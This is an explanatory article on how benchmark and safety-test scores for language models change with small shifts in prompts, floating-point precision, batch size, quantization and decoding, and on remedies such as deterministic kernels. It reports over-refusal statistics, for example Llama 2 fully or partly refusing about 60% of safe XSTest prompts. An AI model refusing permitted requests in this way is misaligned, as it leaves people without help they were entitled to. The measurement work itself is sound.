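# How sensitive AI safety and capability test results are to small changes in prompts, numerical precision and decoding

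## What does a model test measure, and what counts as a small change?

A language model is a program that takes a prompt and continues it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers and researchers compare models by running them on fixed sets of prompts and counting the outcomes. Capability tests count correct answers. MMLU, one of the best known, asks four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Safety tests count how often a model declines harmful requests and how often it wrongly declines harmless ones. Developers publish the resulting percentages in the documents that accompany new models, and people use them to judge whether a model is capable enough or safe enough for a given use.

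The percentages depend on more than the model, however. Rewording the prompt, switching to a different processor or sampling the answer again can change the results on individual test items and sometimes the total. Following one item from prompt to score shows why.

### From prompt to score

Software cuts the prompt into tokens and passes them to the model. The model returns a number for every token in its vocabulary, the logit, which is a raw score for that token as the next piece of text. Logits can be negative and do not add up to anything in particular, so a function named softmax turns them into probabilities:

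pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which the person running the test chooses. The software then selects one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process until the response ends.

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of only three tokens and is about to open its reply to a borderline request. The logits are 2.0 for "Sorry", 1.9 for "Sure" and 0.0 for "Well". At temperature 1, the exponentials are 7.39, 6.69 and 1.00, which gives probabilities of 49%, 44% and 7%. The software draws at random from these, so about half of all runs open with "Sorry" and nearly as many with "Sure". At temperature 0, the formula would divide by zero, so the software uses greedy decoding instead: it takes the token with the highest logit, which is "Sorry" every time. The result would be the same if "Sorry" had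 a logit of 10, so a reader can't tell from the output that the logit margin, the gap between the top two logits, was only 0.1.

The first token affects the rest of the reply because the model computes each later token from the text before it. A reply that opens with "Sorry" usually goes on to decline the request.

The test must then assign a label to each text response. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) explain in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* that this is difficult because one idea can be worded in many ways, and the best automatic tools for recognising that two wordings mean the same thing are the models being tested. When a question has a known answer, a program can extract the model's answer with a text pattern and compare it with the key, but this marks a correct answer wrong if it is in an unexpected format. For open-ended responses,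 testers often use a judge, a second language model that labels the response under written instructions and sometimes makes errors. The score is the average of the labels.

### Reading probabilities or reading text

Many capability tests never let the model write anything. In likelihood scoring, the software appends each answer option to the prompt and adds up the log-probabilities that the model assigns to the option's tokens:

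log P(y | x) = Σₖ log p(yₖ | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁)

where x is the prompt and y the option. The option with the highest total counts as the model's answer. Temperature and random seed play no part, since nobody draws a token.

The way testers score the options can also change which one counts as the model's answer, even when the model and question stay the same. Each extra token lowers an option's total log-probability, so raw totals favour short options. For example, if a one-token option has a log-probability of −1.2 and a four-token option averages −0.5 per token, the short option wins on raw totals, −1.2 to −2.0. If testers divide each total by the option's length, as many do, the long option wins, −0.5 to −1.2 per token.

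Such choices can decide which model looks best. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) scored six Norwegian models under two setups. One presented the question alone and scored the full text of each answer; the other listed the options and scored only their letters (A, B, C and so on). The setups also differed in length correction, metric and averaging. The two rankings were largely reversed, with a rank correlation of −0.6, and the model that came first under one setup came last under the other. The models had 2 billion parameters and were early in training, so the effect may differ in size for mature models. *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust* (2024) compared five ways of reading a model's choice on the same items, including free generation, and concluded that the predictions were not robust.

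Generation scoring lets the model write an answer and then labels the text. This is closer to how people use models, and it is often the only option because many companies do not release the probabilities behind their models' output. For this reason, *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a mathematics benchmark, used likelihood scoring for open models and generated text for closed ones, so a gap between the two groups could partly reflect the method. Generation also gives small changes far more chances to affect the result, because a long answer contains thousands of token choices and any of them can change.

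### What counts as a refusal

A refusal is a response that declines the request and does not deliver what the user asked for. Partial compliance delivers a recognisable part of what was requested and withholds the rest. Over-refusal means declining a request that was safe to answer. Testers set the boundaries between these categories differently, which changes the refusal rate they measure.

XSTest is a set of 250 safe prompts, such as "Where can I buy a can of coke?", that resemble unsafe ones. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, sorted responses by hand into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), fully refused 38% of the prompts and partially refused another 21.6%. *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching* (2024)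 counts only full refusals as over-refusal, which would give Llama 2 a rate of 38%. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) counts both kinds, which would give it 59.6% on the same responses.

Testers also disagree about whether to label a response by what the model says it will do or by the content it provides. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) counts a response as a refusal if it contains a sentence declining the request, even if the requested content follows. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider only the content provided. They sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and labelled the responses with a judge that agreed with humans on 95 of 100 checked cases. The models complied fully in 17% of cases, complied partially in 4%, and declined or otherwise failed to provide the content in 77%. A provider's safety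 filter blocked most of the rest.

"Partial compliance" has no settled meaning. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) uses the term for general, non-actionable information given without any statement of refusal. The judge instructions in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) call such replies "alternative" and keep "partial" for responses that contain some of the specific content requested. The second scheme seems preferable for safety work because it separates a harmless substitute from half of a dangerous recipe.

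Newer training methods have made responses that fall between refusal and compliance harder to ignore. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a method, used for GPT-5, that replaces a refuse-or-comply boundary with rewards for being as helpful as safety allows. This makes such responses to risky questions more common. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 accordingly reports a harmless response rate, the share of harmful prompts for which the response did not facilitate the harm. In one test case, the model declined to name an injection dose but then gave specific details on making an injection safer. The grading, which the card describes as deliberately conservative, flagged many responses of this type for their procedural detail.

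Refusals can also affect capability scores. When Claude Fable 5 declined a benchmark question, an older model could answer in its place. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on DeepLearning.AI, the testing firm Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that included the older model's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure.

### Three kinds of perturbation

A perturbation is a small change to a test run that should leave the task unchanged, such as replacing a colon with a dash in the prompt. The intent of a change matters as much as its size. In Anthropic's card, Fable 5.1's harmless response rate is 94.67% without a system prompt and 99.53% with the one from its consumer product. Adding that system prompt is an intervention rather than a perturbation, because the prompt includes safety instructions meant to change the response.

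Perturbations enter the process at three different points:

| Kind | Examples | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Wording, format, order of answer options | The model reads different tokens and computes different logits |
| Arithmetic | Number format, type and number of processors, batch size | The model reads the same tokens, but rounding shifts the logits slightly |
| Decoding | Temperature, random seed | The logits start out the same, but the software may pick another token |

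Batch size, the number of requests a server processes together, is the least obvious of these small changes, because users cannot control it and usually do not know it. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) isolated arithmetic changes by keeping prompts and models fixed and running each test under 12 configurations, combining two types of graphics processor, two processor counts and three batch sizes. They repeated this in three number formats, BF16, FP16 and FP32. BF16 rounds the most coarsely of the three.

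Quantization, which stores a model's weights or working memory with fewer bits to save memory and time, is a larger change than rounding noise. Rounding noise varies with hardware and load but leaves the stored weights alone. Weight quantization replaces them with coarser ones, so every request runs on the same slightly altered model, and averaging over repeated runs does not remove the difference. Quantization still belongs in the comparison because operators treat the compressed model as a drop-in replacement for the same task, and because it affects responses the same way rounding noise does, by shifting the logits.

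There is also some evidence that the effects overlap. Blagojevich and Sunderland's *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) compares 8-bit and 4-bit versions of two models with the drift that a restart or a different batch produces. For one model, the reference version gave its top answer a probability below 0.7 on 16.3% of the questions. These questions accounted for 98% and 100% of the changed answers in the two 8-bit versions, and 86% and 90% in the two 4-bit versions. Quantization therefore mostly changes answers that were already close, as one would expect of noise. But one 4-bit version also changed its answers to 11 of the 18,125 questions on which the reference version was at least 90% confident.

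### The average and the single item

Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. After a perturbation, 5 of those 70 answers become wrong, and 5 of the 30 wrong answers become right. Accuracy is still 70%, but 10 answers have flipped. The number of flips is gains plus losses, while the change in accuracy is gains minus losses, so accuracy stays the same whenever gains and losses are equal, however many answers flip.

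Compressing a model often changes many of its answers while barely changing its accuracy. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared compressed models with their 16-bit originals. Six quantization methods changed accuracy by at most 2% on seven tasks, but all except the most careful one switched many answers between right and wrong, up to 13.6% of them. Also counting changes from one wrong answer to another would have raised the total on MMLU by 43%.

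Gains roughly equal losses because models tend to favor their right answers by a wider margin, which makes those answers less likely to change. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on MMLU, the probability gap between the top two options averaged 0.758 when the model was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. One 4-bit method accordingly changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones. On a four-option question, any change to a right answer makes it wrong, while only one of the three possible changes to a wrong answer makes it right. Wrong answers change often enough to make up for this, since at least a third of those changes produce the right answer.

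A flip count needs a yardstick of its own, since a model that simply gets worse will also flip more. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) builds one for tests that reorder the answer options. It takes the 16-bit model's answers and replaces a share r of them with random options, choosing r so that accuracy falls to the quantized model's level:

r = (original accuracy − quantized accuracy) / (original accuracy − 0.25)

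With accuracies of 60% and 53%, r is 0.2. Relative to this baseline, quantization made the study's two small models no more sensitive to option order than expected from their loss of accuracy.

Changes in individual responses can also cancel out in a refusal rate, but a new refusal does not offset a newly answered harmful request in the same way. If a model newly refuses three harmful requests and newly answers three others, its refusal rate stays the same, but three people now have content that the model previously withheld. A stable rate therefore gives much less assurance about any particular request than about the total.

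It is even less clear what a stable score on one test implies about another. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, treats every benchmark score as an imperfect proxy for some property and recommends reporting capability and safety behaviour as separate evidence.

Two questions follow. The first is how reliable a single result is. If someone reran the same test with another phrasing, batch size or seed, how many answers or refusals would flip, and how much would the total change? The second is whether we can infer anything about one kind of result from another. If a capability score stays the same after a change, is that evidence that the model still refuses what it refused before?

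## Why can one prompt get different answers under greedy decoding?

On most systems, the same prompt can produce different text under greedy decoding, even though greedy decoding involves no random draw and the model and software stay the same. Because of rounding, the logits differ very slightly from run to run, and when the top two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one comes first.

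### Why the order of a sum matters

Computers store most fractions in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. Sums are rounded to fit, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, 1000 + 4 = 1004, which rounds to 1000, and adding the second 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1000 + 8 = 1008, which rounds to 1010.

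The formats that language models use keep more digits but have the same problem. BF16 stores 7 binary digits after the leading 1, FP16 stores 10 and FP32 stores 23. Yuan and colleagues give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0. In BF16, adding the two small numbers first gives about 1.0078, while adding 0.0016 and 1.0 first gives exactly 1. In FP32, both orders give the same total. More digits make such differences rarer but do not eliminate them. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by Horace He for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, includes a script that adds the same eight 64-bit numbers in 10,000 random orders and gets 102 different totals.

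A model computes its logits through a long series of sums. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, many of these sums have 4,096 terms. Graphics processors (GPUs) divide the work among a hundred or more cores, and the software selects the division estimated to be fastest. How the work is divided determines the order in which the terms are added.

Batch size affects the choice because it determines how much work the cores have to share. With a large batch, every core can compute whole sums by itself. With a small one, some cores would sit idle, so the software splits each sum across several cores and adds the partial totals at the end. In the three-digit example, this would mean adding the two 4s on a separate core before combining them with the 1000.

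The type of GPU matters for a similar reason. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, tried the kind of rule that fast software libraries use to decide how many pieces to split a matrix multiplication into. For the same multiplication, the rule gave 2 pieces on Nvidia's A100, 8 on the L40S and 16 on the H100, because these GPUs have different numbers of cores. Their tensor cores, which do fast matrix multiplication, also round intermediate results differently from one generation to the next, and Nvidia does not document how.

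The number of GPUs can change the answer when operators split one model across several of them, a method known as tensor parallelism. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, show that the number of GPUs doesn't affect rounding in some layers, because each GPU computes complete sums for its own share of the outputs. In other layers, each GPU adds up only part of every sum, and the GPUs then combine their totals. Two GPUs combine two long partial sums, while eight GPUs combine eight shorter ones, so the rounding differs. Changing only the number of GPUs moved the accuracy of Qwen3-8B by more than 4% on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems.

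Most of these differences don't change the text, because the top token usually leads by a wide margin. When one does change a token, it also affects the tokens that follow. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests on Llama-3.1-8B one at a time and then again on a busy server. The two versions of a response commonly matched for hundreds of tokens, but they stopped matching almost immediately after the first token that differed.

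### Server load or thread timing?

Horace He argues in the Thinking Machines Lab article that this variation does not come from the timing of parallel work, which is a common explanation. According to that explanation, the cores finish in an unpredictable order and the GPU adds up their results as they arrive. But timing affects a total only if the cores add to it directly as they finish, an operation known as an atomic add, and the computation that turns a prompt into logits rarely contains one. When he multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical to the last bit.

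The result for one row did change when he multiplied it alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. A server would therefore give the same output each time if it received the same requests at the same moments. But the number of requests from other users changes from second to second, which changes the batch size and the order of addition.

Horace He gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different responses, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

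He then repeated the test with batch-invariant kernels. A kernel is a program that carries out one operation on a GPU, and a batch-invariant kernel adds up each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. This time all 1,000 texts were identical. The comparison is convincing because removing the suspected cause also removed the variation. But the test used a single prompt, so the figure of 80 can't be used to estimate how much answers to a typical prompt vary.

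Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, ran the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, an easy benchmark of school-level mathematics questions, at three levels of server load. With standard software, changing the load alone altered the response text for 790 problems (60%) on Qwen3-30B-A3B and 484 (37%) on Llama-3.1-70B, but altered the final answer for only 33 and 16, respectively. Each model's accuracy stayed within a range of 0.3 percentage points because gains and losses nearly cancelled.

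Thread timing can still change results where kernels use atomic adds. When Cooper and colleagues deliberately used such a kernel, 50 runs gave 50 different results in 15 of 18 combinations of matrix shape and GPU. The argument by He is about the kernels that common servers run, and Gond and colleagues agree that those avoid atomic adds.

### How far accuracy moves

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on benchmark scores. They tested two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which write out long chains of steps before they answer, and two models that answer more directly, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The benchmarks were AIME'24, MATH500 (500 mathematics problems), and the easy, medium and hard parts of LiveCodeBench (LCB), a programming test. Each model ran with greedy decoding in 12 configurations, which covered every combination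 of GPU type (L40S or A100), GPU count (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32).

The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 configurations, in percentage points. Each cell lists the values for BF16, FP16 and FP32, in that order.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-Qwen 7B | DeepSeek-Llama 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 | 9.15 / 5.74 / 0 | 4.60 / 6.00 / 0 | 1.71 / 0 / 0 | 1.92 / 1.30 / 0 |
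| MATH500 | 1.04 / 1.12 / 0.12 | 1.59 / 0.73 / 0.23 | 0.83 / 0.36 / 0 | 0.94 / 0.34 / 0.13 |
| LCB easy | 1.67 / 1.28 / 0.37 | 2.31 / 1.92 / 0.29 | 0.79 / 0.48 / 0 | 1.00 / 0.67 / 0.25 |
| LCB medium | 2.28 / 2.21 / 0.44 | 2.08 / 1.84 / 0.78 | 1.44 / 0.24 / 0 | 0.70 / 0.48 / 0.44 |
| LCB hard | 1.19 / 1.98 / 0.42 | 2.15 / 1.90 / 0.53 | 0.40 / 0 / 0 | 0.65 / 0 / 0 |

The standard deviation of 9.15 points in the first cell amounts to fewer than three questions, because AIME'24 has only 30 questions, each worth 3.3 points. The paper's abstract describes this as "up to 9% variation in accuracy", but the gap between the best and worst runs is larger than the standard deviation. In the six A100 configurations alone, the model got between 11 and 16 questions right in BF16 (36.7% to 53.3%). In FP32 it got 13 right every time.

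On the other benchmarks, the BF16 standard deviations range from 0.4 to 2.3 points. Much of the difference is due to test size, because flips in individual answers average out over more questions. If flips were independent and equally common on both tests, a standard deviation of 9.15 points on 30 questions would shrink to about 2.2 on 500. The measured figure for MATH500 is 1.04. The model gets about 87% of MATH500 right, so it probably also has fewer answers in doubt there. Even on these benchmarks, if two models are each run once with greedy decoding in BF16, a gap of a point or two between them could be due to the hardware.

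The text changed far more often than the score. On MATH500, the same DeepSeek-Qwen model produced at least two different texts across the 12 configurations for 99.6% of problems in BF16, 86% in FP16 and 5.8% in FP32. When the texts differed, the first difference came at token 65 on average in BF16 and at token 1,826 in FP32. On AIME'24 in BF16, the standard deviation of response length for a given question averaged about 9,200 tokens, which makes it harder to show that a new method shortens a model's reasoning.

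The differences are hard to attribute to any one setting. Small batches and A100 GPUs produced slightly more variation in token probabilities, but accuracy showed no clear pattern. A shift in probability changes a token only where the two most likely tokens are nearly tied, and many changed tokens, such as "that" for "the", don't affect the answer.

Sampling several answers per question reduces the problem. At temperature 0.7, with 16 answers to each AIME'24 question, the DeepSeek-Qwen model's average score had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across six BF16 configurations. With 64 answers, the standard deviation was 0.4 points in BF16 and 0.7 in FP32, so the remaining variation probably came from random sampling rather than rounding.

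These models have at most 8 billion parameters. Xin and colleagues found that the generated text still often changes at 30 and 70 billion, but they used GSM8K, where solutions are short and both models get about 94% of the problems right. Their results therefore provide little evidence of how much a larger model's score would change on long, difficult problems.

### Remedies and their costs

Engineers can make the rounding errors so small that they rarely matter, or they can fix the order of addition.

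Running everything in FP32 takes the first approach, but it uses much more memory and time. Yuan and colleagues developed a less demanding version, LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 and converts each layer's weights to FP32 just before using them. It gave the same AIME'24 score in all six A100 configurations. The order of addition still varies, so the logits differ by tiny amounts, and two tokens with extremely close logits can still swap ranks. LayerCast saves less time than memory because the GPU has to read the converted FP32 weights.

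Batch-invariant kernels fix the order of calculations for each request, but they run more slowly because they can't use some GPU optimizations. In the Thinking Machines Lab test, 1,000 requests to Qwen3-8B took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after some tuning. Open-source serving programs soon adopted the idea. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the version in SGLang, one of the most widely used of these programs. In tests with 50 trials each, the standard mode produced up to 18 different texts from one prompt, while the new mode always produced one. The equivalent feature in vLLM, another popular program, is still in beta according to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*.

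Gond and colleagues object that this slows down every request when only a few need repeatable output. When one of 11 simultaneous requests needed it, SGLang had to use the slower kernels for all of them, and total speed fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second. In their alternative, the server generates tokens quickly and then recomputes them in fixed-size blocks. The server keeps everything up to the first mismatch and redoes the rest. Only requests that need repeatable output are checked, and more than half of those passed without corrections.

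Other recent methods keep the fast kernels. *CoRun* (2026) and *BlockLock* (2026) hold the batch shape constant, so the software need not change the order of additions. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that outputs differ because the serving program switches between kernels as the batch changes. Their system, Detent, fixes the choice of kernel in advance. The large slowdowns of 2025 are therefore no longer a good reason to run tests without repeatable output.

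Most of these methods work only if the type and number of GPUs stay the same. Zhang and colleagues allow the number to change by making all GPUs follow one fixed tree of additions, whether there are one, two, four or eight. Cooper and colleagues allow the type to change with a system called ReproFuse. Like LayerCast, it stores weights in BF16 and computes in FP32, but it avoids the tensor cores and splits each sum according to the size of the matrices alone.

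They compared the methods on A100, L40S and H100 GPUs, using three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and four benchmarks. In ordinary BF16, the output text differed on at least one of the GPUs for between 31% and 100% of problems. LayerCast reduced this to 0.51% or less. With ReproFuse, 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark showed no differences. In the twelfth, the text differed for one GSM8K problem, but the answer was the same. They traced the difference to the attention step, which ReproFuse does not yet control. Every test ran on a single GPU, so they leave open what happens when a model is split across several.

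| Remedy | Reported cost | What can still change the text |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 throughout | Twice the memory and time of BF16 | Extremely close pairs of tokens |
| LayerCast | 34% less memory than FP32 | Extremely close pairs of tokens |
| SGLang's deterministic mode | 34% slower on average in the tests by LMSYS | A different type or number of GPUs |
| SGLang's and vLLM's modes on several GPUs | 1.67 to 10.3 times the standard latency, according to Xin and colleagues | A different type or number of GPUs |
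| *BlockLock* | 5.4% to 6.9% more latency | A different type or number of GPUs |
| Detent | 4% to 17% more latency | A different type or number of GPUs |
| ReproFuse | 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast | Attention on some GPUs; a different number of GPUs |

A repeatable result is no more likely to be right. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) points out that a model can be wrong in a repeatable way. Fixing the order can also hide useful information, because repeated runs no longer reveal near-ties like the earlier one between "Sorry" and "Sure".

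### Other causes that look like rounding noise

Two runs can also disagree because the prompt itself has changed, as Cooper and colleagues found with Llama 3.2. Its chat template, the standard text that software wraps around a user's message, includes the current date. A test that runs past midnight, or that uses one GPU on Monday and another on Tuesday, therefore sends the model different tokens. For this reason, up to 37.60% of problems appeared to diverge between GPUs in comparisons that should have shown no differences. The researchers solved this by setting the date to a fixed value. The Llama 3.1 prompts that Yuan and colleagues print all carry the date 26 July 2024, so a changing date probably did not inflate their Llama results.

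Software bugs can also be mistaken for noise. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes a fault on the Google-designed chips (TPUs) that run some of its Claude models. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the system occasionally dropped the most probable token from the list of candidates at temperature 0. The model computed probabilities in BF16, but the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, had moved some operations to FP32 to save time. As a result, operations that should have identified the same top token sometimes produced different results. The engineers added a workaround.

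In late August 2025 they rewrote the token-selection code to fix the mismatch properly and removed the workaround, which had been hiding another bug. The system used a faster, approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and for certain batch sizes and model configurations this method returned completely wrong results. Ordinary rounding swaps tokens that the model rates almost equally, so either choice is usually reasonable, but this bug could make the system drop the best token and pick a much worse one. The same prompt might work on one request and fail on the next, and the fault could appear or disappear when engineers switched on their debugging tools.

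Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and believed it might also have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. The company reversed the change in September, switched to an exact method and moved some other operations to FP32, accepting a small loss of speed.

Users had been complaining since early August, when the first of two other bugs began to degrade responses. Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations did not detect the decline. The company said this was because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and because its engineers had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Because the three bugs overlapped, nobody can tell how visible the token-selection fault would have been alone. Anthropic has since developed tests that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and it plans to run quality checks continuously on the systems that serve its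 users.

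## When does a small numerical shift change the chosen token?

Under greedy decoding, a rounding difference changes the chosen token only if it gives another token the highest score. Whether it does depends on how far ahead the leading token was and how much the rounding difference changed that lead.

### The flip condition

Let z₁ and z₂ be the two highest logits, and let g = z₁ − z₂ be the logit margin. At temperature 1, softmax makes the top token exp(g) times as probable as the runner-up, so the margin is measured in nats, the unit of natural logarithms. The top token is 1.1 times as probable as the runner-up at a margin of 0.1 nats, and 148 times as probable at 5 nats.

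Now suppose that a different batch size adds an error e₁ to the first logit and e₂ to the second. The new margin is

g′ = (z₁ + e₁) − (z₂ + e₂) = g + (e₁ − e₂)

The runner-up takes the lead when g′ falls below zero, which means when

e₂ − e₁ > g

An error that shifts two logits equally does not change which is larger. In the earlier example, "Sorry" had a logit of 2.0 and "Sure" had 1.9. If a run raises both by 0.06, "Sorry" still wins. If it instead lowers "Sorry" to 1.94 and raises "Sure" to 1.96, "Sure" wins. When no logit moves by more than ε, the margin can shrink by at most 2ε, so the top token cannot change if its margin is larger than 2ε.

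Under this explanation, the chosen token changes because the margin between the top two tokens is small, rather than because the numerical error is unusually large. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* tested this by comparing BF16 with FP16. The errors that could change the order of the top two tokens were about the same size whether or not the formats chose the same token, but the margins were 100 to 1,000 times smaller where they chose different tokens.

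Token changes were also concentrated at small margins in an experiment on batch size. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran Qwen2.5-0.5B in FP16 on the same texts one at a time and then in batches of 32. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions (0.19%). All 62 were among the 1,405 positions (4.3%) with margins below 0.05. Repeating the unbatched run changed no tokens, so batching caused the changes.

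Even among those 1,405 positions, the chosen token changed at only 4.4%. The shift still had to favour the runner-up and exceed the margin, and about half of all shifts were exactly zero because the error was smaller than the smallest step FP16 could represent.

The limit of 0.05 applies only to that FP16 run. In BF16, which has three fewer binary digits of precision, typical shifts were eight times as large. In a comparison of the three formats, tokens flipped at 320 of 32,640 positions in BF16, 45 in FP16 and none in FP32. In a later BF16 test on mathematics problems, tokens flipped at margins of up to 0.5.

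In one BF16 test, batching changed the margin at more than half of the positions in 256-token texts but at none in 512-token texts. A tester who used only 512-token texts would have concluded that the model was perfectly repeatable.

A third-ranked token can also become the top choice, though this is less common. Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026, *MarginGate*) examined which token replaced which when the batch changed. In four Llama and Qwen models, 94% to 99% of flips were swaps between the top two tokens, and the rest stayed within the top three. In the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, only 70% of flips were between the top two, and in about 10% the token chosen in the other run was outside the top 50. Near-ties therefore explain almost all flips in the first four models but leave some unexplained in the fifth.

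### From margins to a flip rate

The flip condition applies to one token at a time. To estimate how many tokens will flip, one also needs to know how common small margins are. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, gives this approximation:

flip rate ≈ ρ × E|Δg| / 2

Here ρ is the share of positions per nat of margin, for margins just above zero, and E|Δg| is the average absolute change in the margin.

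The derivation is simplest if every margin changes by the same amount s. A change towards the runner-up flips each token whose margin is below s. If the density ρ is constant over that short range, those tokens make up a share ρ × s of the total. Half of the changes widen the lead instead, so the flip rate is ρ × s / 2. If the changes vary in size, s becomes their average size.

With a density of 0.1 per nat and an average shift of 0.05 nats, 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5% of positions have a margin small enough for the shift to change the chosen token. The token changes at half of these positions, or 0.25% of the total, which is one token in 400. The density is realistic, as Felicio estimates 0.097 per nat for Gemma-3-4B, an open model from Google.

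The derivation assumes that:

- shifts narrow margins as often as they widen them;
- the size of a shift does not depend on the margin;
- shifts are small enough for the density to be roughly constant over their range;
- only the top two tokens compete.

Felicio checked the first assumption on 372 altered models and found that, when margins were small, a median of 50.4% of shifts narrowed them. The third and fourth assumptions hold less well. Larger margins are less common, so the formula predicts some flips that do not happen, and it also leaves out flips to a third token. These errors partly cancel, and the median ratio of actual to predicted flips ranged from 0.93 to 1.09 across the study's five text collections.

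The formula also gives the right order of magnitude for the batch experiment. If 4.3% of positions have margins below 0.05 nats, the density is about 0.86 per nat. The shifts had a standard deviation of about 0.0105 nats, and the average absolute shift can't be larger than that, so the predicted flip rate is at most 0.45%, compared with a measured rate of 0.19%. The density is almost nine times the Gemma figure, probably because a model with half a billion parameters often has low confidence in its predictions of how a Wikipedia article will continue.

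The same change to a model can alter more decisions on one set of inputs than on another, depending on how many of the inputs have small margins. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) reports the effect of compressing a small model that picks one of several options in a single step. On familiar tasks, 4% of items had a margin below 1, compared with 59% on public test sets, and compression changed more decisions on the public sets.

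When shifts are much larger than the margin, the original order hardly matters and the chance of a flip approaches 50%. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) applied 4-bit quantization to two models that fill in several tokens at a time. Where the margin was below 0.1, 47% of tokens flipped in one model and 51% in the other.

Even when quantization changes no answers, it can narrow a model's margins, so that a smaller further perturbation is enough to change an answer. *HiFA4* (2026) examined questions that a model answered correctly both in BF16 and after 4-bit quantization of its attention step. The simpler of two quantization methods noticeably narrowed the margins on these questions. This is compatible with Felicio's finding that shifts near zero go both ways, because if quantization shrinks every margin by a similar percentage, large margins lose a lot and tiny ones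 barely move.

### Two ways to measure how far a model has moved

Felicio mainly asked which summary statistic best predicts the number of changed tokens. The study covered 802 altered copies of 19 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The nine kinds of alteration included several forms of quantization, pruning (setting some weights to zero), removing whole layers and adding random noise to the weights. Each copy read the same text as its original, so a changed token could not affect later predictions by changing the text they were based on. At every position, Felicio recorded whether the most likely token had changed and how much the probabilities of all tokens had changed.

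Let p be the original model's probabilities for the next token and q those of the altered copy. There are two common ways to measure the distance between them:

Total variation = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

KL divergence = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Total variation is the amount of probability that has moved from some tokens to others. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages the log-ratio of each token's two probabilities, weighted by the token's probability under the original model. Reports on compressed models usually give KL.

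Suppose the original model gives two tokens probabilities of 52.5% and 47.5%. If a copy gives them 49% and 51%, total variation is 0.035 and KL is 0.0025. If a second copy shifts them twice as far, to 45.5% and 54.5%, total variation doubles to 0.07, but KL quadruples to 0.0098. For small changes, KL grows with the square of the shift, while the change in the margin between the tokens and the expected number of flips grow in proportion to the shift.

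Taking the square root of KL would solve this for a single token. But reports first average KL over many tokens, and the result then depends on how the change is spread. If 100 positions each shift by 1 unit, the average shift and the average squared shift are both 1. If 10 of the 100 shift by 10 units and the rest do not shift, the average shift is still 1, but the average squared shift is 10. Average total variation tracks the average shift, while average KL roughly tracks the average squared shift. Mathematics solutions resemble the second case because the model is nearly certain of most tokens and most of the change falls on a few. A given KL therefore meant fewer flips on mathematics problems than on ordinary prose.

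Total variation was close to the flip rate. The ratio of flip rate to total variation had a median of 1.05 and was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. By contrast, the ratio of flip rate to the square root of KL varied fourfold across models and texts.

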